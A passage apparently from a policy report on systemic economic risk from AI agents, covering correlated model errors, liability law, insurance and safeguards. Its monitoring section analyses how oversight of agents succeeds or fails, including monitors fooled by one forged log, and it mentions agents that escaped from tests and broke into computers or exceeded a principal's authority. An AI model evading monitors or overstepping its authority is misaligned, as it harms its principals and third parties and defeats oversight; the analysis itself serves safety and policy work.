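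This conclusion describes the conditions for a systemic failure and does not claim that agents have caused one. Business Quarter reports that the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The lack of a cascade so far is therefore weak evidence that agents would be safe in those functions.

The same *Financial Stability Report* links some of the recent amplification within markets to hedge funds, many of which use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds. Information from market participants suggests that when funds reduced their borrowing, they contributed to a rise in French bond yields, and so to a fall in prices. Similar strategies therefore seem to have amplified a shock, as the second view predicts, but there was little spillover to other markets, including British government bonds.

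A slower failure might go unnoticed. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record outside advisers to the Bank distinguishing contagion that spreads within minutes of a supplier's outage from errors that build up gradually across firms and may become visible only when someone compares the firms. Suppose that agents at 50 lenders use the same model, which underestimates losses on one type of loan by 1 percentage point. If each lender holds £200 million of these loans, each would lose £2 million more than expected, which it could mistake for bad luck. Together they would lose £100 million more than expected. The incident record is better evidence against a sudden cascade than against this kind of shared error.

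### The electricity grid

A failure that began with agents could also reach the economy through electricity. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) examine a smart grid in which AI agents help to trade and manage power. They consider four dangers: trading agents may copy each other and make prices swing, agents may keep prices high without explicit agreement, interactions between different kinds of agents may make markets chaotic, and agents may communicate in ways nobody designed. They warn that a mistake in such a grid could cause a widespread blackout and bring society to a halt.

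Darius and colleagues base this warning on what they describe as exploratory scenarios, drawn from recent research. A scenario can show that a chain of events makes sense, but not how likely it is. They also caution that systemic risks depend on the domain, and that the structure of a financial collapse probably won't recur elsewhere. Evidence about bank runs therefore can't be assumed to apply to power grids.

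One important difference is that electricity supply and demand must balance from second to second. Suppose a million households have agents that charge their cars at 5 kilowatts each when power is cheap. If the price drops at midnight and every agent responds at once, demand jumps by 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large power stations. If the agents start at random times over half an hour, demand rises by only about 170 megawatts a minute. More varied models would not help, as with the risk rules in Kohli's simulation.

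There is strong evidence that blackouts can cascade and affect other sectors. On 28 April 2025, the voltage in Spain's grid rose too high and generators began to disconnect, many to prevent damage. This pushed the voltage higher and made more generators disconnect. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Trains stopped, and card payments and phone networks failed in many places. AI agents did not cause that blackout, and there is no documented case of interacting agents starting one.

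## Who would be liable in law

A court can order someone to pay for harm without settling the philosophical dispute over responsibility gaps. Under the law as of December 2026, when one agent harms one customer, whoever put the agent to work must usually pay. It is not clear who must pay when thousands of agents together cause a bank to fail.

### The user answers for the agent

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, it argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own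 actions, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But Sookman (2024) calls the result an incremental step from earlier cases about simpler automated tools.

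Contract law takes a similar approach. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. The drafters, who finished in 1999, foresaw that these programs might one day act autonomously and expected courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent". A federal law from 2000 also protects these contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

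The woman whose shopping agent bought an unwanted service plan would probably have to honour it under these rules. There are limits, though. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, mention a United Nations model law under which the user of an automated system is responsible for its contracts unless the other side knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A retailer has no reason to question one service plan at £8 a month. If the agent had ordered 40 washing machines for a private house, the retailer should have checked. (A model law is a template, and binds nobody until a country enacts it.)

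California has gone furthest in stopping defendants from blaming the AI. Its *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers everyone along a delegation chain. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow because it removes only that defence.

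The Dutch data protection regulator has rejected the excuse too. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit claimants, many from minorities, as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The regulator replied that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

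### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, paid far more for its software's mistakes. On 1 August 2012 it began using new trading code, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders switched it on. While processing 212 customer orders, the server made about 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares within 45 minutes.

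Knight lost more than $460 million. The stock exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, and Knight had to honour the rest. It survived by raising $400 million from investors within days, and merged with a rival the following year. In October 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined it $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls against mistaken orders. The SEC did not need to prove that anyone meant to place those orders.

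This case supports the view that there is no accountability gap, because Knight paid even though its software ran without human approval and nobody at the firm wanted the trades. It was an easy case, however, because Knight had made the mistake, bore most of the loss and held all the records. The SEC found that Knight's orders had contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the stocks. Some other investors therefore bought or sold at worse prices than they would otherwise have got, and the fine did not compensate them.

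### Proving who caused the loss

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Under this test, no firm in the treasury example would be liable, even a careless one, because the bank would still have failed if that firm had not withdrawn its money.

Courts have relaxed the test in other settings. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court considered insurance policies that covered businesses for closures caused by disease near their premises. The government had closed businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic because of cases all over the country, so no local case was necessary for the closures. The court held that each case was still a cause. It compared the cases to 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. That reasoning fits the treasury agents well, but the judges were interpreting insurance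 contracts, so a court might not extend it to negligence.

American law offers another model. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed a tumour that she blamed on a drug her mother took during pregnancy, but she could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue the main manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. If a court treated the 40 treasury vendors this way, each would owe £30 million. But in *Sindell*, one manufacturer had made the pills, and the woman lacked only the evidence to identify it. Complete records of the bank run would not identify one responsible vendor, because no vendor could have caused the failure by itself.

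Even under a relaxed test, the claimant would have to prove that someone was careless. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can explain itself. A defendant is not usually negligent for failing to prevent what no reasonable person would have foreseen. California's ban on the autonomy defence doesn't change this, because it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A developer could not argue that the model acted by itself, but it could make the nearly equivalent argument that nobody could have predicted what the model would do.

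The rules can also discourage firms from monitoring their agents and keeping better records. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring creates evidence of what a firm knew, so a firm can more plausibly plead ignorance if it monitors its agents as little as possible.

### Money lost without damage

The biggest obstacle may be that negligence law often does not compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss without any injury or damage to the claimant's property. It usually does compensate people for injury, damage to their property, and the financial losses that follow from either.

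*Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from the early 1970s, shows how sharply the law can separate profits lost through physical damage from other lost profits. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that was melting steel. The factory recovered £368 for damage to the metal in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. The power cut also stopped it from completing four more melts, which would have earned £1,767. It recovered nothing for those because the loss did not result from damage to any metal.

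Courts still apply this rule to much larger accidents. A gas leak near Los Angeles that began in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses with purely financial losses could not sue the gas company for negligence. Judges worry that one careless act can cause financial losses for an almost unlimited number of people, and that nobody could insure against all their claims.

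Nearly all the harm from a bank run, a flash crash or a day without card payments is pure economic loss, because nobody is injured and no property is damaged. Knight's fine did not depend on the rule on pure economic loss, because a regulator can punish a breach whether or not anyone could sue over it.

Purely financial losses are sometimes recoverable. Moffatt recovered his because Air Canada had given him information that it should have expected him, as a customer, to rely on. A treasury vendor has a similar relationship with the firms that hire it, but not with the bank's shareholders or other creditors. The general negligence provision in French law covers any kind of damage, while its German counterpart protects listed interests such as health and property and usually excludes pure economic loss. The same bank run could therefore produce valid claims in France that would fail in Germany,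 although a French court would still need proof of fault and causation.

### Caps and empty pockets

A victim with a contract can avoid much of this by suing under it, but contracts usually cap what the supplier must pay. After the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions, less than 2% of that sum. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta proceed with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. If Delta proves them, the cap might not apply.

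Liability caps are often set at about a year's fees. If each treasury client paid its vendor £20,000 a year, a vendor with 100 clients would owe at most £2 million, while its equal share of the bank's loss would be £30 million. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making promises about how agents will behave, because the main risk is unexpected actions, which suppliers cannot predict. Regulators can help buyers negotiate. The British financial regulator already requires firms that outsource important work to obtain certain commitments from the supplier, such as access to data and warning of serious problems. Suppliers of computing services responded by offering financial firms special terms.

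The Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes voiding contracts that shift a leading AI developer's liability to other businesses. It would also let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, which usually means that a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave them to divide it up. For catastrophic harm, the institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes making the developer liable without proof of fault and exempting the companies and users further down the chain. A victim would then not have to pursue 40 vendors, but would depend on one company's ability to pay.

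No change to contracts would help if the defendants ran out of money. A vendor with £10 million in assets can lose no more than £10 million, however large the judgment. This limit also weakens its incentive to be careful. If one bank notice has a 1-in-500 chance of causing a £1.2 billion loss, the expected harm is £2.4 million, but the expected cost to the vendor is at most £20,000. The vendor would therefore have no financial reason to spend £50,000 on a test that removed the danger.

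### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

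Several of its provisions address problems that AI creates. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one once the claimant shows it is likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale because of a software update or because the product kept learning, as Matthias's lift did. Companies cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract.

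The directive covers only some kinds of damage, however:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Pure economic loss |
| Damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work | Damage to property used only for work |
| Loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work | Loss of data used for work |

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. If an agent deleted a woman's family photographs, she might recover the cost of restoring them. If it signed her up for a £288 service plan, she could not claim. Nor could a company whose agent emptied its accounts. The directive does not cover the treasury run, because the losses are purely financial and most of the victims are businesses.

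A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. The withdrawal matters most for the tracing gap, in which nobody can establish what happened inside a system. The directive would have done little for the fault gap, because a claimant would still have needed a defendant at fault, and national law would still have decided whether pure economic loss counted.

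### American bills

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to lead to disputes over who pays. With federal legislation moving slowly, suing under existing law is one of the main routes to compensation for now (Axios, 2026, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

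The most far-reaching proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives have published as a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would address a weakness in current law, because a third party has no contract with the developer. States could also adopt stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

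How much the draft would help after a bank run depends on what counts as an action against a third party. An agent that breaks into another company's computers clearly acts against that company. A treasury agent that withdraws its client's money from a bank is using the client's right to do so, and the bank is harmed only because thousands of others do the same. Courts would also have to decide whether such a withdrawal was "unintended", since the client wanted the agent to pull money out of a troubled bank. Most of the measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law.

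Other bills are narrower or spread liability differently. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). This second bill would apply to the break-ins by agents that escaped from tests, but not to an authorised withdrawal.

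Unlike the European directive, the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, covers harm to businesses as well as consumers. It also has a separate section on unfair limits to liability. A company that only deployed the AI could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Victims would then usually pursue the defendant with the most money.

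Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and disclosure. Regulators might learn more about shared weaknesses, but the victims of a failure would lose one of the few parties they could sue.

### Correlated behaviour and the regulators

Reed and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London examine regulation rather than private lawsuits in a July 2026 paper. They argue that regulation can miss problems that arise when agents behave alike. Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, but agents built on similar models and data can converge on one strategy without any agreement. Regulators' tools for protecting the financial system as a whole were designed for human failures, and may miss failures that emerge from agents' interactions.

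The paper overstates the contrast between agents and people by describing correlated human behaviour as always intentional. Depositors have run on banks for centuries without planning it together, and portfolio insurers sold on the same Monday in 1987 without agreeing to. Regulation has long had trouble with harm that nobody intended. Agents make the problem worse if they act alike more often or leave less time to respond.

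More convincing is the argument about where regulators place responsibility. Most rules apply to the firm that uses an AI system, on the assumption that it understands and controls the risks. In practice the developer may know the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the purpose but not the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the user as the party mainly responsible but extend regulation to its suppliers. (Microsoft, which would be among those suppliers, funded the research.)

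They also suggest judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This is workable for one agent, but it would miss the risk from the treasury agents as a group. Their shared model misreads notices less often than human treasurers do, so each agent would pass, yet they still empty the bank when they all make the same mistake. A regulator that checked each of the 4,000 firms separately would therefore need a second standard for the whole group, such as a limit on how much money can move because of the same mistake.

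Financial regulators supervise the bank in that example, and perhaps the vendors, but they may have no power over the firms, which are ordinary companies managing their own cash.

### What insurers will pay for

Insurance could pay victims when defendants cannot, but insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest of them removes cover for injury or property damage arising from generative AI from a firm's general liability policy. W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, has written a much wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Those policies matter more for a financial failure, because general liability policies seldom cover purely financial losses.

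Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer policies through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than promised. These policies suit a firm whose agent gives bad advice or fails at its task, but their limits are far below £1.2 billion.

Insurers most fear a single fault that causes many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI supplier that caused 10,000 losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers each of the 4,000 treasury firms for £300,000. If their agents misread notices independently, about eight firms claim after each notice, and the insurer pays £2.4 million. If the agents share a model, the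 average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing after 499 notices in 500 and £1.2 billion after the other. It would have to hold enough capital to pay the £1.2 billion, or cap its total payments and leave most of the loss with its customers.

Liability insurance also pays only when the policyholder is legally liable. It can cover what a bankrupt firm owes, but if a court finds that no firm was careless, or that the law doesn't compensate the loss, the insurer owes the victims nothing. A bank could instead insure itself against a run and claim without proving anyone's fault, but its insurer would face the same problem with the size of the losses.

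### The bank's failure in court

These rules would probably treat the people harmed in the treasury example very differently:

| Claim | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A firm sues its vendor because moving the money delayed wages | It could well win, up to the cap in the contract |
| The failed bank's liquidator sues the firms | It would probably lose, since each firm had a right to its own deposit |
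| The liquidator sues the vendors or the developer | Doubtful, because the loss is purely financial and fault and causation are hard to prove |
| A regulator acts against the bank or its managers | It may succeed if they broke rules on managing cash, but a fine would not repay the victims |

The developer is still the defendant most worth suing. A claimant would have a much better chance if the developer had known of the flaw and hidden it, or if a law like the SAFE AI Act applied and a court interpreted it in the claimant's favour. If neither were true, the firms that withdrew their £5 million in time could rely on contracts, while the bank's shareholders and unpaid creditors would have to rely on negligence law.

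## Which safeguards would work

Compensation would come years after the bank failed, if it came at all, so regulators and researchers have looked for ways to prevent such a failure, interrupt it, or at least settle in advance who must answer for it. Few of these safeguards are rules yet, and many would stop either a common shock or a cascade, but not both.

### Limits on shared dependence

Nagaraj and Lee want regulators to limit dependence on any single foundation model, but no major financial regulator has set such a limit. In the treasury example, the bank can pay out £10 billion, half the value of its 4,000 corporate deposits. If no model managed more than 40% of that value, a mistake by one model would move at most £8 billion and the bank would survive. The limit would have to apply to each bank separately, because a model with a fifth of the whole market could still manage most of the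 deposits at one bank.

A limit would also force some firms to use a less accurate model. Suppose the firms spread evenly over five models, each of which misreads one notice in 300 instead of one in 500. Needless withdrawals would rise from an average of £40 million per notice to about £67 million, but three models would have to misread the same notice to bring down the bank. If their mistakes were independent, that would happen about once in 2.7 million notices. Ross and colleagues found agreement between different companies' models, which suggests that it would happen more often, perhaps much more often. More providers would also do little about shared selling rules. Kohli's slower sales and varied settings worked better against those.

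Britain has a law for overseeing shared suppliers, though it sets no limit on how many firms may use one. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A designated supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents and give regulators information. Regulators can give it orders, and can restrict its work for financial firms if it disobeys.

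Computer Weekly reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA in January 2026 for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, and that the two regulators agreed in April to take steps. The Treasury had still not designated any critical suppliers by then, so the UK's rules for such suppliers applied to no one. The European Union's financial regulators had already named 19 critical technology suppliers under a similar law in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of foundation models.

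Both laws suit an outage like CrowdStrike's better than the treasury run. They aim to keep services working, and a model that stays online but misreads a bank's notice might not count as a disruption. The British law is also limited to services for financial firms, and the 4,000 firms in the example are ordinary companies. The bank's survival could therefore depend on a developer that supplies no financial firm.

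*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, contains 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions. The FSB calls the practices a "menu" and says they are not an international standard, so no institution has to follow them. One practice covers the risks of using outside suppliers, including dependence on a few of them. The FSB also warns that reliance on common models can make institutions behave alike and worsen a crisis. But a bank that follows the practices can count only its own suppliers, so it cannot tell how many competitors use the same model.

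The FSB adds that suppliers may change the model behind a service without adequate warning. A cheaper safeguard would be to release such changes in stages, as CrowdStrike began doing with its updates after its 2024 outage. If a developer gave a new model version to 5% of the treasury firms for the first week, a fault that appeared that week would affect 200 firms and move £1 billion. Staging would not help with a flaw that stayed hidden for months, such as one that only a rare kind of notice reveals.

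### What monitoring can stop

Firms can also let agents act and use other software to catch mistakes. In the fourth chapter of their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee work out when this is fast enough. They model an agent whose risk drifts towards a limit, such as a cap on borrowing, while monitors take readings at intervals. Monitoring can keep the agent within the limit only if

time to detect + time to react < distance to the limit ÷ speed of drift.

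The same reasoning applies to the bank. It can lose £10 billion before it is in trouble, so if £20 billion leaves evenly over an hour, someone has 30 minutes to notice and respond. If the money leaves over ten minutes, they have five. An emergency loan that takes 15 minutes to approve would save the bank in the slower run but not in the faster one.

Detection takes time because a single odd reading may be noise. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the average time to detect a problem is

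Δ × (½ + ln(1/α)/D),

where Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerated rate of false alarms and D measures how much each reading reveals. For an illustrative trading agent they use Δ = 0.1, α = 0.001 and D = 0.2. Detection then takes about 3.5 units of time, well within the 20 available. Cutting false alarms tenfold raises it only to 4.7. But if each reading revealed a tenth as much, detection would take about 35 units and come too late.

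Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the error variance to 60% of a single monitor's, and no number of monitors can reduce it below 50%. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that all read the same log, so that one forged log causes all five to fail. More monitors also don't help with a problem that none of them checks for. If every monitor counts an agent's payments and none checks who receives them, an agent that sends the usual number of payments to a thief looks normal.

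They also advise monitoring what an agent attempts as well as what happens. If a control blocks every oversized order, the firm's exposure looks healthy even if the agent keeps trying to exceed its limit. A record of attempted orders would reveal this.

### Irreversible actions

Nagaraj and Lee reach a much bleaker conclusion about irreversible actions, as they did for the worst losses from a single agent. Suppose such actions occur at random, at an average rate of Λ. The chance of at least one during a period T is

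1 − e^(−ΛT),

and they prove that this is the same whatever the number of monitors, the frequency of readings or the power to intervene. If an agent makes an irreversible error once in 1,000 working days on average, the chance of one in a 250-day year is 22%. Only prevention lowers it. Removing the agent's access to nine-tenths of the dangerous actions would cut the rate tenfold, and the chance to 2.5%.

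Like the earlier proof, this one assumes that nobody can catch the action before it completes. It also assumes that monitoring changes neither how often such actions happen nor the behaviour that leads to them. That excludes an obvious benefit of monitoring, which is that a firm can shut down an agent that has begun to behave strangely before it does something irreversible.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that monitors can catch an action if there is a delay between starting and completing it. They count such a delay, for instance a bank's hold on large payments, as prevention because the bank builds it in beforehand. Someone who believes in monitoring could recommend the same delay, so on this point the dispute is partly about words. Their argument still implies that adding monitors is no substitute for the delay.

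Their result also concerns the chance that any irreversible action happens, whereas the treasury run consists of thousands of such actions. Each withdrawal may be final within seconds, but the bank can survive 2,000 of them. If someone stops the run after 500, £2.5 billion has gone and the bank is still sound. Monitoring can therefore stop a cascade even if every step is irreversible. It can't save a firm from one enormous trade or one leak of its customer records, and Nagaraj and Lee are right to put prevention first in those cases. Stock markets already use prevention. The American rule that Knight Capital broke requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange.

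Economic harms differ widely in how far anyone can undo them:

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Unwanted card purchase | Usually, through a refund or a dispute with the card issuer |
| Trade at an absurd price | Sometimes; exchanges cancelled the most extreme Flash Crash trades, but Knight had to honour most of its own |
| Deleted database | Yes, if the firm has a backup the agent could not reach |
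| Instant bank transfer | Only if the recipient gives the money back |
| Leaked customer records | No |
| Forced sale of a bank's assets | No, because the buyers keep what they bought cheaply |

It can also become too late to undo a mistake. A firm that withdrew £5 million by mistake can return it the same afternoon, and if enough firms do so, the bank recovers. But once the bank has sold assets at a loss to meet the withdrawals, returning the deposits restores its cash without recovering the £1.2 billion it lost on the sales.

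### Stopping a failure in progress

In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market in a meltdown caused by faulty AI. She did not announce a rule.

Older safeguards of this kind are already in force. US exchanges pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Britain and the European Union require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once. These rules apply to AI agents as to any other trading software.

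A pause works if it gives buyers time to arrive, as the five-second pause did in the Flash Crash. But investors may rush to sell before a pause they see coming. Suppose an agent must sell by the evening. Selling now costs it 1%, and being locked in by a pause would cost 10%. It should wait if it estimates the chance of a pause at less than 10%, and sell at once if the chance is higher. As prices approach the level that triggers the pause, more agents decide to sell, and their sales make the pause more likely still. Agents that estimate the odds in the same way would all sell at about the same price.

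In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it hit both within half an hour of opening, reaching the second only a few minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that a breaker can raise volatility and make the market more likely to reach the threshold.

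The design of a trading halt seems to matter at least as much as the decision to have one. The US circuit breaker has worked better than China's. It halted trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The first two US thresholds are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, so investors had less reason to fear that the market would close as soon as it reopened.

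False alarms are another problem. A system that checks for faulty AI once a minute during the 390-minute American trading day, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each time, would stop the market needlessly about ten times a year. A halt also keeps people from selling when they need cash for reasons unrelated to the panic, and can push selling into markets that remain open.

Switching off a shared model would be riskier than pausing a market, because it would be a common shock. The 4,000 treasury agents would stop withdrawing deposits, but they would also stop paying wages and suppliers. In a share market, the shutdown would remove buying agents as well as selling ones. Holding only large withdrawals from one bank until a person confirmed them would do less damage, but could frighten the bank's other depositors.

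British banks have only part of the power this would require. Since October 2024 they have been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to 72 hours more than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The treasury withdrawals involve no fraud, so the rule would not apply. Unlike a trading venue, which can halt trading when honest investors panic, a bank generally has to pay honest depositors who ask for their money.

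Breeden also described experiments, run with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to find which features of trading agents cause herding. One idea is to build public policy goals into what agents try to achieve. In a bank run, such an agent would leave its principal's money in the bank for the good of others. A firm would be foolish to choose this agent if its competitors' agents were free to withdraw, so the goal would have to be compulsory or part of a mutual commitment like the coalitions in FRAIL.

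### When a person must approve

Breeden doubts that people can realistically approve every agent action. The Financial Stability Board says an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, so staff cannot follow its decisions in real time as firms use more agents. It adds that firms may need other AI systems to help with monitoring. Breeden separately told the forum that regulators had not designed the existing rules with autonomous agents in mind.

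The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October, calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB also removed advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not reason like people. The change is sensible because a manager who trusts an agent as she would a colleague may assume that it understood an instruction it took literally.

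Triggers would help the treasurer who has time to check only 48 of her agents' 400 daily transfers. If they select the riskiest 48, she can spend the full ten minutes on each. Triggers might also save the bank. A £5 million withdrawal would exceed almost any threshold, so 4,000 treasurers would receive approval requests on the same morning. If they all read the bank's notice, only about 40 would misread it, too few to harm the bank, but if they read only the agent's summary that other lenders have cut the bank off, most would probably approve. The safeguard therefore depends on whether the approver sees the original evidence. It also weakens once withdrawals begin, because a treasurer who has read the notice correctly may still want to withdraw before others do.

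### Keeping basic services running

If a failure can't be stopped, other institutions might keep essential services going. Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, citing Power Banking, a programme Ukraine launched in 2022 to keep banking available in wartime. She also asked whether the most important firms need completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild their core systems from scratch.

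Her main concern was cyberattacks. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar warning from Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB. He told financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms or in technology they share. A backup bank is of little use if the same fault disables it, so it would need different software. It would also need a recent copy of the failed bank's balances, which gives attackers another place to look for that data.

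This safeguard would work best after an outage in which customers' money still exists but they can't reach it. In the treasury run, though, the bank has lost £1.2 billion. Another bank could take over its card and wage payments, which would keep the payment system working after the bank failed, but somebody would still have to bear the loss.

### Authority and responsibility along the chain

The safeguards described so far would limit the harm from agents without settling who should answer for it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that authority and accountability pass down a delegation chain together. An agent that delegates part of a task would pass on only the permissions needed for that part. It would also check the work of the agent below it and sign a statement of its findings, so that each principal could follow the chain without inspecting every link.

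Permissions of this kind would have prevented the dispute over the washing machine. The shopping agent could have carried a digital permit for one purchase of up to £440, with no repeat payments, and the retailer's system would have rejected the service plan. The courier's agent could have received a permit limited to the delivery fee. The woman would have had to make the effort to decide beforehand what "around £400" meant, but an agent can't exceed a limit that the payment system enforces.

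The same permits would give the bank much less protection. A firm could reserve £1 million of its deposit for Friday's wages, and the vendor's agent could then move only £4 million. If all 4,000 firms did this, the agents could still withdraw £16 billion without exceeding their authority.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "liability firebreaks" in long chains. At certain points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability, since the agent has no money. A firm whose wages were late could then claim from its vendor without working out which agent further down had made the mistake. But the company would be liable to its client, and the treasury firms got their deposits out. The bank's shareholders and creditors lost money,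 and because they are not part of any chain, only liability rules that protect third parties could help them.

Identity systems address a more basic problem, which is that a bank may not know whose agent it is dealing with. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for agents, live monitoring and logs of what agents do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the systems people use to log in to websites, so that an agent could prove who had authorised it and for what. Either would support Barr's call for explicit consent to specific actions. Google's payment protocol for agents, published in September 2025, uses signed records of what a customer asked for and approved.

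These are voluntary standards or research proposals. Breeden warned that competing protocols could split the market into "walled gardens". If one company's system could not read another's logs, tracing would still fail where a task passes between them. Complete logs would also record much of what people buy and where they keep their money, so someone would have to decide who may read them and for how long.

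Share trading offers a precedent, since the European Union has required investment firms since 2018 to identify the algorithm responsible for a trade in their reports to regulators. But each firm assigns its own codes to its algorithms, so regulators could not tell from the reports that 50 firms' algorithms rely on one foundation model. The reports are also not due until the end of the next working day, so regulators may receive them long after a flash crash.

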